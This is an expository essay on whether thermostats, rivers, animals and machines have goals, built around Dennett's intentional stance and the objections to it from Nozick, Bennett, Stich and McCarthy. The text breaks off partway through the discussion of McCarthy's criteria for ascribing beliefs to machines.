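# Whether thermostats, rivers and robot vacuums have goals, and the intentional stance as a test for agency

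## What it means to say that a thing has a goal

A goal is ordinarily understood as an end that someone or something is working towards. Few people doubt that humans and dogs have goals. But people also speak of many other things as having goals, including plants, machines, storms and rivers, and philosophers and biologists have never agreed on how much of this talk is true. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes a well-known approach, which is to treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, predict its behaviour on that basis, and see how accurate the predictions are. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance.

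A thermostat switches a boiler on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. A river runs round hills and through gaps until it reaches the sea. A robot vacuum crosses the floor, hits a chair leg, turns and carries on. We can say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, the river is trying to reach the sea, and the vacuum is trying to clean the floor. These sentences are easy to understand, but it is harder to say what would make them true, because a speaker can mean at least four different things by "it is trying to".

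### Ending up, serving, steering and wanting

To say that a process has a goal means, at minimum, that it usually ends in a certain state. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and most rivers end at the sea. These outcomes are predictable, but hardly anyone would call the bottom of the bowl the marble's goal. Samir Okasha (2022) describes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* how the philosopher Ernest Nagel added a special condition to his definition of goal-directedness to exclude the marble. Okasha finds the condition obscure, and thinks that no definition based only on a system's behavior has excluded the marble and still gotten the other cases right.

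The speaker may instead mean that the thing has a function, a job it is there to do. The thermostat and the vacuum have functions because people built them for a purpose. A heart also has a function, which on the standard account in biology is whatever effect led natural selection to favour hearts. Nobody built the river and natural selection did not shape it, so it has no function in either sense, though a canal along the same course would.

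A thing can have a function without having a goal. A stag's antlers are for something, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers are structures, and only activities, processes and the creatures that carry them out are candidates for having goals. A broom has no goal either, though it is for cleaning floors, just as a robot vacuum is. So the vacuum's function cannot by itself show that the vacuum has a goal.

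A single behaviour can also have a function that differs from its goal. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, who wrote in 1973 about freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the plankton move to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright argued that this is the movement's goal, while its function is to keep the oxygen supply steady, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be something like escape from predators, but accepts the lesson that a behaviour's function may be something that merely goes along with its goal. The two often coincide, though. If a bird dances to attract mates, it makes practically no difference whether one calls attracting them the function of the dance or its goal.

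The plankton also illustrate a stronger claim, that something steers the process towards its end. Nagel and others who drew on cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, looked for two signs of steering. Plasticity means reaching the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means compensating for disturbances to stay on course. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. Steering in this sense requires no mind or desire, and a thermostat does it. A robot vacuum that turns away from a chair leg is steering too, although avoiding a chair is different from heading towards a clean floor. Watching the behaviour may not reveal which end the steering serves. Light and oxygen rise and fall together in a pond, so the lamps were needed to tell them apart.

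The strongest claim is that something in the thing wants the end. Researchers who study animal minds often keep the term "goal-directed" for this case. Okasha describes a test for it proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenters then use conditioning to make that reward worth less to the rat. If the rat presses the lever anyway, the pressing is only a habit. To count as goal-directed, the action has to depend on whether the rat still has the outcome as a goal. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn when the reward comes to depend on a different action, and he argued that rats meet both requirements. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, since a creature could act on something like a desire without being able to reason about means and ends.

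Some of the disagreement about goals therefore comes from two people using the same sentence to make different claims. By the standards of Nagel, or of the biologist Ernst Mayr, an insect's flight towards a light is goal-directed. In the debate about animal minds, the same flight is an example of mere instinct, which is contrasted with goal-directed action. Once the two sides notice this, they have little left to argue about in the insect's case. Wanting is more troublesome, partly because saying that a thing wants something also involves saying that it perceives and thinks. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains that taking the intentional stance towards a thermostat would mean saying that it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would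 raise it.

### Wanting what does not exist

Perceptions, thoughts and wants all have what philosophers call intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, gloss as "aboutness". A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something. It is misleading because it suggests doing things on purpose, which is only a small part of what it covers. A fear of spiders has intentionality because it is about spiders, whether or not the person intends to do anything.

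The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he held that every mental phenomenon has an object ("in love loved, in hate hated, in desire desired") and that no physical phenomenon has one in this way. In a 1911 appendix, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry, he added that this relation is odd, because if one thing is larger than another, both must exist, but if someone is thinking of something, only the thinker must exist. The 1874 book also spoke of the "intentional inexistence" of objects, by which Brentano meant that they exist in the mental act, a view he later changed. Tim Crane's *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* shows that readers often mistake this phrase for the later point that the object need not exist.

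A person can want a two-ton diamond, to use Dennett and Haugeland's example, even if no such diamond has ever existed or ever will. They want the diamond itself, not the idea of it, which they already have. Wants also depend on how their object is described. Suppose that Jones is the Mad Strangler, but I don't know it. I may hope that Jones will marry my sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. But if I am sitting next to Jones, I am sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever I think about it.

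An animal can have the goal of reaching something that no longer exists. A salmon swims back towards the stream where it hatched, and it may do so even in a year when the stream has dried up. Reaching the stream is still its goal. Okasha counts this against any attempt to define goals by feedback alone. The example also suggests a rough check on whether a river has a goal. If the sea were taken away, the water would run to wherever the ground was then lowest, and nothing in the river would still aim at the sea.

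If having a goal involves intentionality, one has to ask whose it is. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the American philosopher John Searle distinguishes three cases using remarks about thirst. "I am thirsty", when true, reports intrinsic intentionality, because the speaker really has a desire to drink, whatever anyone else says or thinks. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" has derived intentionality, because it really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. "My lawn is thirsty" ascribes as-if intentionality. It is a figure of speech, used because the lawn is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty. Searle adds that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality, just as the lawn's thirst is not a kind of thirst.

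Maps and pictures, like the French sentence, get their meaning from people. So, presumably, does the "20" on a thermostat's dial, which somebody printed there to mean 20 degrees. But when Searle says that the thermostat perceives a change in temperature, he takes himself to be speaking figuratively, as he does about the lawn. He considers these distinctions almost too obvious to need stating. Dennett has never believed that anything, including a person, has intrinsic (some writers say "original") intentionality.

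### An alarm clock and a chess program

Dennett approaches the question through prediction. He describes three stances, which are strategies for predicting what a thing will do next.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the materials and assuming that the thing will work as designed. Nearly everyone treats an alarm clock this way. John McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, describes a traveller who sets the clock in a motel room and wakes to it without thinking about how it works. If the alarm is set for seven, it will ring at seven, whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions are reliable only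 while the clock works properly. For a clock full of liquid helium, as Dennett remarks in *True Believers* (1981), one has to go back to physics.

We could also take the intentional stance towards the clock and say that it wants to wake the traveller and believes it is now seven. We would then predict that it will ring at seven, which we could already predict more simply from the design stance.

All three stances have some use with a chess program. The physical stance is hopeless for predicting moves, since it would mean tracing the electrical energy through every part of the machine, but it works well for predicting that nothing will happen when someone has pulled out the plug. From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions step by step to find the exact move. That too had become impractical by 1971, when Dennett wrote that the best chess computers were too complex for even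 their own designers to predict this way.

An opponent can still predict the computer's moves by treating it as a rational agent. The opponent first works out what the computer ought to believe given its situation, including where the pieces stand, what the rules allow, and perhaps that the opponent is careless with knights. The computer ought to want to give checkmate and, short of that, to win pieces and protect its own. The opponent then works out the best move for a player with those beliefs and wants, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett explains, for example, that the computer will not take a knight because it knows that this would lead to the loss of its rook, and it does not want that to happen. The intentional stance rarely identifies a single move, but in a typical position it narrows a great many legal moves to the ones worth considering, perhaps half a dozen by Dennett's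 estimate.

In the 1971 paper, "rational" means only that the design is the best one for the goals, given the rules and the information available. The intentional stance can therefore miss errors in the design. If a programming error makes the machine throw away its queen in some rare position, a person who follows the program line by line will predict the blunder, but a person who asks what a good player would do will not. Dennett sees no conflict in switching between the stances. He assigns the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to the person redesigning it, and the physical stance to the person repairing it.

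Dennett calls something an intentional system if one can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, as the computer's opponent does. In 1971 he used the label cautiously, without implying that the computer really had beliefs and desires. A reader who disliked those words could call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. Ten years later Dennett had dropped this caution, and argued that any system for which the strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense.

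### Inside the thing, or in the description

That stronger claim seems to fall on one side of an older argument about what makes such descriptions true. Dennett sets out the two usual positions about belief, and they apply to goals with little change.

According to realists, having a belief is like having a virus. It is an internal fact that an observer can guess at from the outside, and that somebody who knew enough about the brain could check. On this view, the salmon has a goal only if some state inside it represents the home stream and helps to produce the swimming. The state need not be conscious. Okasha thinks such a state is the best hope for anyone who wants goals to be objective facts. It is much less clear that this account can cover everything biologists have called goal-directed, since a tadpole's development would count only if something in the tadpole, presumably in its genes,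 represented the adult frog.

Interpretationists think that having a belief is like having style or talent. Whether someone has style is a matter of interpretation, not of finding an organ of style, and the answer can depend on the interests of the person asking. In biology, this view can lead to scepticism about goals. Psychologists have found that from an early age people see purposes everywhere, including where there are none. Okasha suggests that a firefly's display, a tadpole's development and the workings of the immune system may have nothing in common except that they all strike us as the pursuit of an end. In that case we would be projecting goals onto nature. Biologists might then want to give up talking about goals, or keep doing so as a useful fiction, as they do when they explain that a female rat kills her malformed young because she does not want to waste resources on them.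 The ethologist David McFarland went further and held that even humans are deluded when they take their own actions to be goal-directed.

Dennett thinks we don't have to choose between realism and interpretationism, and claims to hold something of both. On this view, belief is an objective phenomenon, but we can discern it only by using the intentional stance as a predictive strategy, and confirm it only by seeing how well that strategy works. How well the stance would work for a given thing doesn't depend on whether we choose to take it. As Dennett observed in 1971, a chess player can refuse on principle to treat the computer as wanting anything, but will then be checkmated.

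## A lectern, lightning and visiting Martians: what it takes to pass Dennett's test

To predict what a thing will do from the intentional stance, we first have to decide what it believes and wants. If we could choose any beliefs and wants we liked, the stance would fit everything, because some combination of them would make any behavior sensible. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives rules for choosing them.

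### Choosing the beliefs and desires

The basic rule is to attribute to a thing the beliefs it ought to have, which are mostly truths that matter to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. We assume that a man who watched someone load a gun knows it is loaded, and he would have a hard time persuading us otherwise. But we don't assume that somebody who spent an hour in a crowded room knows the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, even though they could, because hardly anyone cares about it.

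A false belief needs a special explanation, and Dennett thinks the explanation will consist mainly of true beliefs. A drinker who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. He may have hallucinated the snake, but the rest of his beliefs are ordinary.

The rule for desires is similar. We attribute the desires the thing ought to have, which for people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We then add desires for whatever it believes is the best means to those ends. Very specific desires usually depend on language. It is hard to see how a creature that couldn't speak could want a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Speech can even force people to want something more exact than before, as when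 a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many.

We then assume that the thing is perfectly rational, which means it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. We weaken this assumption as circumstances require. Finally, we work out what such an agent would do.

According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way is a believer, and there is nothing more to being one. It has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. Presumably the same goes for wanting something. Dennett himself calls this claim perverse. People pass the test easily. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet secret service, everyone would be surprised. Yet we could immediately predict dozens of consequences, which we couldn't do with any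 practical extension of physics or biology. The President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, there would be a news conference, and people would write letters to newspapers about the editorials.

### From a chess player to a bolt of lightning

The chess computer passes too. Every position calls for a new prediction, and its opponent has no other practical way to make one.

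Dennett also applies the strategy to much simpler things. He writes that once a clam believes there is danger, it will keep its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed. This is right, but attributing this belief to the clam gives us only about one prediction, which we could also make by saying that a disturbed clam stays shut for a while.

Dennett also uses the example of an apple tree. In a place with late spring storms, growers should plant varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring, since that is when they want to blossom. A grower can use this advice without knowing any botany. A warm spell can bring a tree into blossom before the last frosts, and it is natural to say that the tree mistook the warm spell for spring. That mistake has roughly the history that Dennett requires of a false belief, because the tree was right about the warmth and wrong only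 about what it meant. But we can predict little else about an apple tree by asking what it thinks.

An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect an underground water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. You can protect the pump by making another, better path more obvious to the lightning.

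Dennett concedes that his list includes useful metaphors and perhaps "outright frauds". But he declines to sort the things that really have beliefs and desires from those we just find it useful to treat as if they did, a task he thinks would be endless. He argues that even in the worst cases the strategy works "at least a little bit", which distinguishes them from things for which it never works.

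Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern always does. If correct prediction is enough to make something an intentional system, then the lectern is one, and so is everything else.

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the intentional stance does not help us predict what it will do. We already knew it would do nothing, and we chose the belief and desire we attributed to it to fit.

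This reasoning is harder to apply to lightning. Dennett did learn from the electrician how to protect his pump. But the electrician presumably knew already that a good conductor in the right place would carry the strike, and chose the talk of wants and trickery to fit. That talk fits either outcome, since we can say the lightning was tricked if it hits the pump and wasn't if it hits the conductor. To predict which it will hit, we would have to know beforehand what sort of thing deceives lightning. Dennett's rules don't help, because a bolt of lightning has had no experiences from which to form beliefs, true or false. We are also supposed to work out what it ought to want from "its place in the world and its purpose", but lightning has no purpose, so we look at where it goes and call that what it wants, as we did with the lectern.

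Lightning has one advantage over the lectern, because the electrician's story sums up many different strikes in a form that a homeowner can use. That may be all Dennett meant by "a little bit". But the story yields few predictions, and the full test requires many, so lightning probably fails. The clam and the apple tree are doubtful, since Dennett doesn't say how many predictions are enough for a thing to have beliefs.

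### Observers who do not need the stance

If the lectern fails because we could already predict its behavior, then whether a thing passes seems to depend on who is predicting. Dennett admits that talk of what a thermostat wants is a crutch for people who are not mechanically minded, and that engineers can do without it. Engineers may need such talk to predict a space probe, but somebody cleverer might not. It would be very odd if whether the probe had beliefs depended on how clever the observer was.

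The philosopher Robert Nozick took this objection to its conclusion. He imagined vastly intelligent Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as clouds of particles rather than brokers and bids. They can calculate days in advance what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anybody as wanting to buy or sell. From their point of view, we would not be believers at all. Whether we have beliefs and goals would then depend on who is observing us, and only observers with our intellectual limitations would say that we do.

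Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone in an order for 500 General Motors shares. They can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But if he had moved his fingers differently or used other words, or if someone else had placed the order, the market would have responded in the same way. Dennett compares Martians who don't realise this to someone who has studied one spark plug in great detail without realising that other devices would work in the same socket.

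His second example is a prediction contest. An Earthling and a Martian watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the car slowing at an intersection five miles away, which prevents a collision. The Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the Earthling knew nothing about the intersection.

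When Dennett gave this as a talk in Oxford, someone pointed out that the Earthling is a physical object too, so the Martian could have calculated what the Earthling was going to predict. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a piece of machinery with almost no information about the car had produced a true sentence about where the car was going to be.

The stockbroker is the better of the two examples, because the telephone call mainly shows how much work the stance saves. A sufficiently patient Martian could work out that the market would have done the same thing if the broker had used other words, and could repeat this for millions of variations. But it would find no reason in physics to group just the broker's movements in these cases together, because they share no physical feature that sets them apart from all the movements that are not orders for shares.

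Bennett thinks Dennett should have turned this point into a requirement. Under what Bennett calls the unity condition, we may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical in the water. We have no reason to say it is trying to get food, because the link between the chemical and the movement already covers every case. But some animals get food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. We can predict that such an animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow, and we could not restate that prediction in terms of a single stimulus or movement.

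The condition also gives a clearer answer about lightning. The same kind of electrical forces produce all the strikes, so attributing a desire to reach the ground doesn't unite events that lack a shared physical explanation. Bennett might let us say that the clam believes there is danger if it closes in response to many kinds of stimulus that have only danger in common, but not if just one kind makes it close.

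### A description shorter than the data

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained what he meant by a "real pattern", using a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A series has a pattern if some description shorter than the complete list reproduces it exactly, and it is random if none does.

Dennett illustrates this with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars is much quicker. Even if the printer has made some mistakes, we can describe the bars and then list the exceptions.

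If nine of the dots are wrong, listing the mistakes takes 90 bits, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 things and so can pick out any one of 900 dots. Allowing another 50 bits to describe the bars brings the total to 140 bits instead of 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 mistakes this way would take 2,250 bits, which is worse than sending the whole picture. A more efficient code can record random mistakes at that rate in about 900 × (¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ 4⁄3) bits, or roughly 730. Describing the bars brings the total to about 780, so a much noisier pattern remains. When half the dots are wrong, no code saves anything on average, so there is no longer a pattern.

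On this account, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can find it. This is a good answer to Nozick, because the length of the description doesn't depend on how clever the Martians are.

Dennett has a still better answer in the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's future perfectly, as the Martians can predict ours. Yet mathematicians have proved that some arrangements of cells would work as a general-purpose computer, and a computer can play chess. An observer who realised that a huge arrangement of cells was playing chess could predict what it would do next by looking for a good move, instead of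 calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. This is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes far less calculation.

Under this definition, though, the lectern seems to pass the test after all. If we record its position every second for an hour, we get a list of 3,600 entries. We could replace the whole list with "It stays where it is", but also with "it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there". The second description is longer than the first but still far shorter than the list.

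The obvious fix is to compare the description with rival descriptions as well as with the full data. Giving the lectern a belief and a desire makes its description longer but no more accurate. But nobody has a comparably short description of the chess player that leaves out what it is trying to do. This is a better reason for rejecting the lectern than the one Dennett gave in 1981, because it doesn't depend on what we happened to know beforehand.

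"It is trying to achieve checkmate" is a short description partly because it relies on the listener to know the rules of chess and have some idea of what a sensible player does. Dennett considers a similar shortcut for sending pictures made of dots. We could call one picture A and another B, and then send a single letter, but a general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and the names would be as long as the pictures. The rules of chess must also be counted as part of the description. But we need to count them only once for all games, and the idea of a rational agent is useful for many things besides chess.

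### Is the goal real, or only the pattern?

Even if the patterns are real, there may be more than one correct account of what a thing wants. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones regards as noise, so he is wrong less often, but he has to work much harder for each bet. Both get rich. When Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, Jones replies that he would have lost his money by betting on an illusion.

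Then Jones and Brown turn to a woman called Ella. Each has an interpretation of her beliefs and desires that predicts her behaviour well over the years, but the two sometimes disagree. Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's doesn't. If she does, Dennett argues, this doesn't necessarily prove Brown right about what she wanted. Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. If their predictive records are equally good overall, there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs, and the choice is up to the observer.

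This is hard to accept, because most people would say that Ella either wanted to die or did not, and that something about her settled it. Dennett grants that in the last few seconds the evidence would come to favour Brown, but he says that anyone who could have predicted this earlier, from the details, would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. That explains why neither man could have predicted it, but not why those details are irrelevant to what Ella wanted.

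Dennett's reply to Nozick shows that how well an interpretation predicts a thing's behaviour is an objective fact. This limits which interpretations are acceptable. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but as Dennett points out, nobody has ever got rich by betting on them. Whether the thing actually has the goal that the interpretation mentions is a further question, and Dennett's argument supports saying that it does only if having a goal is nothing more than fitting the best interpretation.

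Dennett's readers disagree about how much of a realist he was about beliefs and agency. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay written with AI systems in mind, takes him to mean that whether something is an agent depends on the observer, although how well the stance models it for a given observer is an objective fact. But in 1981 Dennett said he wanted to discourage the idea that a thing could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which he describes what he saw as an emerging consensus that there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, but that we can't in practice do without talking about them. Millhouse (2021) also finds it unclear how realist Dennett's view of patterns is, and proposes a stricter criterion. Roughly, a physical system has a pattern to the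 extent that a short computer program could faithfully translate its states into the pattern. This should count against interpretations that someone has to adjust case by case.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a physical part of an object, but physicists have good reason to take such points seriously. "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. If goals are like centres of gravity, then a chess computer's desire for checkmate is real in the sense that it belongs to a very good description of the computer. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks a goal must be a state inside the thing. Dennett declines to say whether his view is a kind of realism.

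### Short change at the lemonade stand

All of this assumes that we know what a rational agent would do, and that the thing in question more or less does it. The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people are often irrational in ordinary ways that we can easily describe. An astronaut sends a spacecraft into a spin because he forgets to allow for the gravity of a nearby asteroid, even though he can see it through the window. A man with a severe chocolate allergy knows that a chocolate bar will give him hives for a week, but wants it anyway and eats it. If people could have only the beliefs and desires of an ideally rational agent, we could not describe either man this way, and psychologists who study how people reason badly would have nothing coherent to study.

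Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. One, the "hard line", is that when somebody is irrational, we can no longer describe them in terms of beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, for instance, Dennett writes that there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes when they seem to contradict or deceive themselves. He also tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the answer was no. Dennett thinks it would take quite a story to convince us that the man really believed rabbits were birds.

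Perhaps so, but most mistakes are not like that. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich concludes that the boy is not very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that there is no fact about what he thinks. And natural selection need not have made us rational, because it favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that once fell ill after eating something may do best to treat everything similar as poisonous, even if nearly all of it is harmless.

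The "soft line" starts with an ideally rational agent and then makes allowances for the weaknesses of the particular person or animal. Dennett at first doubted this approach, comparing it to adding a rule to chess that a game is legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. He later granted, in a passage that Stich quotes, that we constantly correct our expectations of people by experience. He insisted only that what we learn this way is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework".

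This seems the better reply, and it fits the instruction to revise rationality downward. We have to be careful not to make up a new weakness for every failed prediction, since that would be tailoring again, as with the lectern. But the boy's weakness at sums isn't tailored in this way, because it leads us to expect that he will give the next customer the wrong change too.

Stich prefers to drop the ideal altogether. He thinks we understand other people's beliefs by comparing them with our own. We can make sense of the boy because we also make mistakes in arithmetic, but we struggle with the insane and with very strange creatures because they are too unlike us. If he is right, the difficulty of saying what a clam believes is as much a fact about us as about clams, and what we count as a belief again depends partly on the observer.

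Stich's other worry is about the word "ought", and it matters more for things that are not human. Ought a frog to believe that an insect is flying off to the right, or only that there is some food there? Or ought it to believe that if it flicks its tongue in a certain way, something nice will end up in its mouth? Ought it to want as many offspring as possible? Stich thinks that we have no real idea what these questions mean. All three beliefs lead us to expect the same flick of the tongue, so we can't choose between them on the basis of a single successful prediction.

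One way to make progress is to look at more of the animal's behaviour instead of asking what it ought to think. Bennett considers a monkey that gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. It might want its companions to believe there is a leopard, or merely want them to climb a tree. To find out, we would need cases in which climbing a tree is not the right response to a leopard. If the monkey also calls in those cases, and its companions respond in some other way that suits the danger, the wish to get them up a tree doesn't explain the calls. Bennett thinks this is as close as we can get, without language, to showing that the monkey wants the others to believe something.

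## The thermostat: three beliefs, one goal and a switch

A thermostat does much less than a monkey, and engineers know exactly how it works. If people disagree about whether it wants anything, the disagreement can't come from missing facts about what happens inside it.

### Holding a room at 20 degrees

A simple wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals, one of which expands more than the other as it warms. The strip bends as the temperature changes, so it works as a sensor. It closes an electrical switch when the room is cold enough, which turns the boiler on, and opens the switch when the room is warm enough, which turns the boiler off. The dial adjusts how far the strip has to bend, and so sets the temperature the device will maintain, which engineers call the set point.

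Suppose someone sets the dial to 20 degrees. If the boiler came on just below 20 and went off just above 20, it would keep starting and stopping. To prevent this, the thermostat leaves the boiler as it is while the temperature is within a band around the set point. With a band of two degrees, the boiler comes on at 19 and goes off at 21.

One evening the room is at 20 degrees and cooling, with the boiler off. At seven o'clock it reaches 19 and the boiler comes on. The radiators take a few minutes to heat up, so the room falls to 18.8 before it starts to warm. At half past seven it passes 20 and the boiler stays on. At eight it reaches 21 and the boiler goes off. The radiators are still hot and take the room up to 21.2, after which it cools until the boiler comes on again at about ten. The boiler was off the first time the room was at 20 degrees and on the second time, because between 19 and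 21 its state depends on which of those limits the room last reached.

This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the actual temperature and the set one drives an action that shrinks the gap. If somebody opens a window, the room cools to 19 degrees sooner and the boiler runs for longer, although the thermostat cannot detect the window. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, the result would be positive feedback, which widens the gap. The boiler would come on at 21 degrees and make a warm room hotter.

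The thermostat therefore has persistence. It also has some plasticity, because it can bring the room to about 20 degrees from any colder temperature, but it always does so in the same way. When the room is at 30 degrees, the thermostat can only keep the boiler off.

### The torpedo and the clock

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) proposed that feedback of this kind makes behaviour purposeful. They wanted to classify a thing's behaviour by what affects it and what effects it has, without examining its insides. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of an attempt during the Second World War to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the paper became central to the new field of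 cybernetics.

Rosenblueth and colleagues start with active behaviour, in which an object supplies its own energy, unlike a thrown stone. They call active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a goal, a definition they admit is vague. They add that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some time to direct the behaviour. A snake striking at a frog gets these signals only before the strike, which is too fast to correct, whereas a target-seeking torpedo gets them all the way to its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour like the torpedo's, in which the object continually corrects its movement according to the remaining error.

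This definition excludes many machines. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but somebody can also fire it at random. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. The definition does include the torpedo, which is "intrinsically purposeful".

The approach also suggested an explanation for a medical condition. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a machine following a moving light will swing in the same way if it corrects each error by too much. They suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

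A heating system fits their definition well, though they don't discuss thermostats. The thermostat alone doesn't fit, because it supplies none of the heat, and they class anything that only controls energy outside itself as passive. If anything has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, it is the thermostat and the boiler together.

The thermostat also avoids a difficulty that the torpedo faces. If the target sinks before the torpedo arrives, the torpedo gets no more signals from its goal, just as a salmon gets none from a stream that has dried up. But a thermostat compares the room with a setting in the device itself, so it can, in a limited sense, aim at something that never exists. If someone turns the dial to 30 in a draughty house with a weak boiler, the boiler may run all winter without the room reaching 30.

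### Too hot, too cold and OK

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", went further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that thermostats can have beliefs and listed them. His thermostat has the same two-degree band and one goal, which is that the room should be OK.

| Room temperature, with the dial at 20 | What the thermostat believes | What it tells the boiler |
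|---|---|---|
| 19 or below | The room is too cold | Come on |
| Between 19 and 21 | The room is OK | Nothing |
| 21 or above | The room is too hot | Go off |

The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. It doesn't even have a belief about whether the heat is on. At 20 degrees, it believes the room is OK whether the room is warming or cooling, so we can't tell from its beliefs alone whether the boiler is running.

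McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, since we can understand the device well without them. He chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy, and partly because the device is simple enough to show clearly what the ascription involves.

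Ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine becomes more useful the less we know about its internal workings. Even programmers with a program's complete source code may be unable to observe its state or simulate it fast enough to predict what it will do. If it goes wrong, they may find the fault sooner by working out which false belief to ascribe to it and then looking for the part of the program that represents that belief.

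To convey information, an ascription must also distinguish the machine's present state from other states it might be in, or the machine from other machines. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold does this, because an hour ago it may have believed the room was OK. The belief ascribed to Dennett's lectern, that it is at the centre of the civilised world, never changes, so we learn nothing about the lectern's present state by ascribing it.

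### Judging all the beliefs at once

McCarthy did not think anyone could give a general definition of what it means for a machine to believe a particular thing. He proposed instead that we judge a whole assignment of beliefs. Such an assignment is a rule B that determines, for every state s of the machine and every sentence p, whether the machine believes p in state s. The table gives such a rule for the thermostat. McCarthy's "second order" definition of belief is a set of criteria for deciding whether B is a good rule for that machine.

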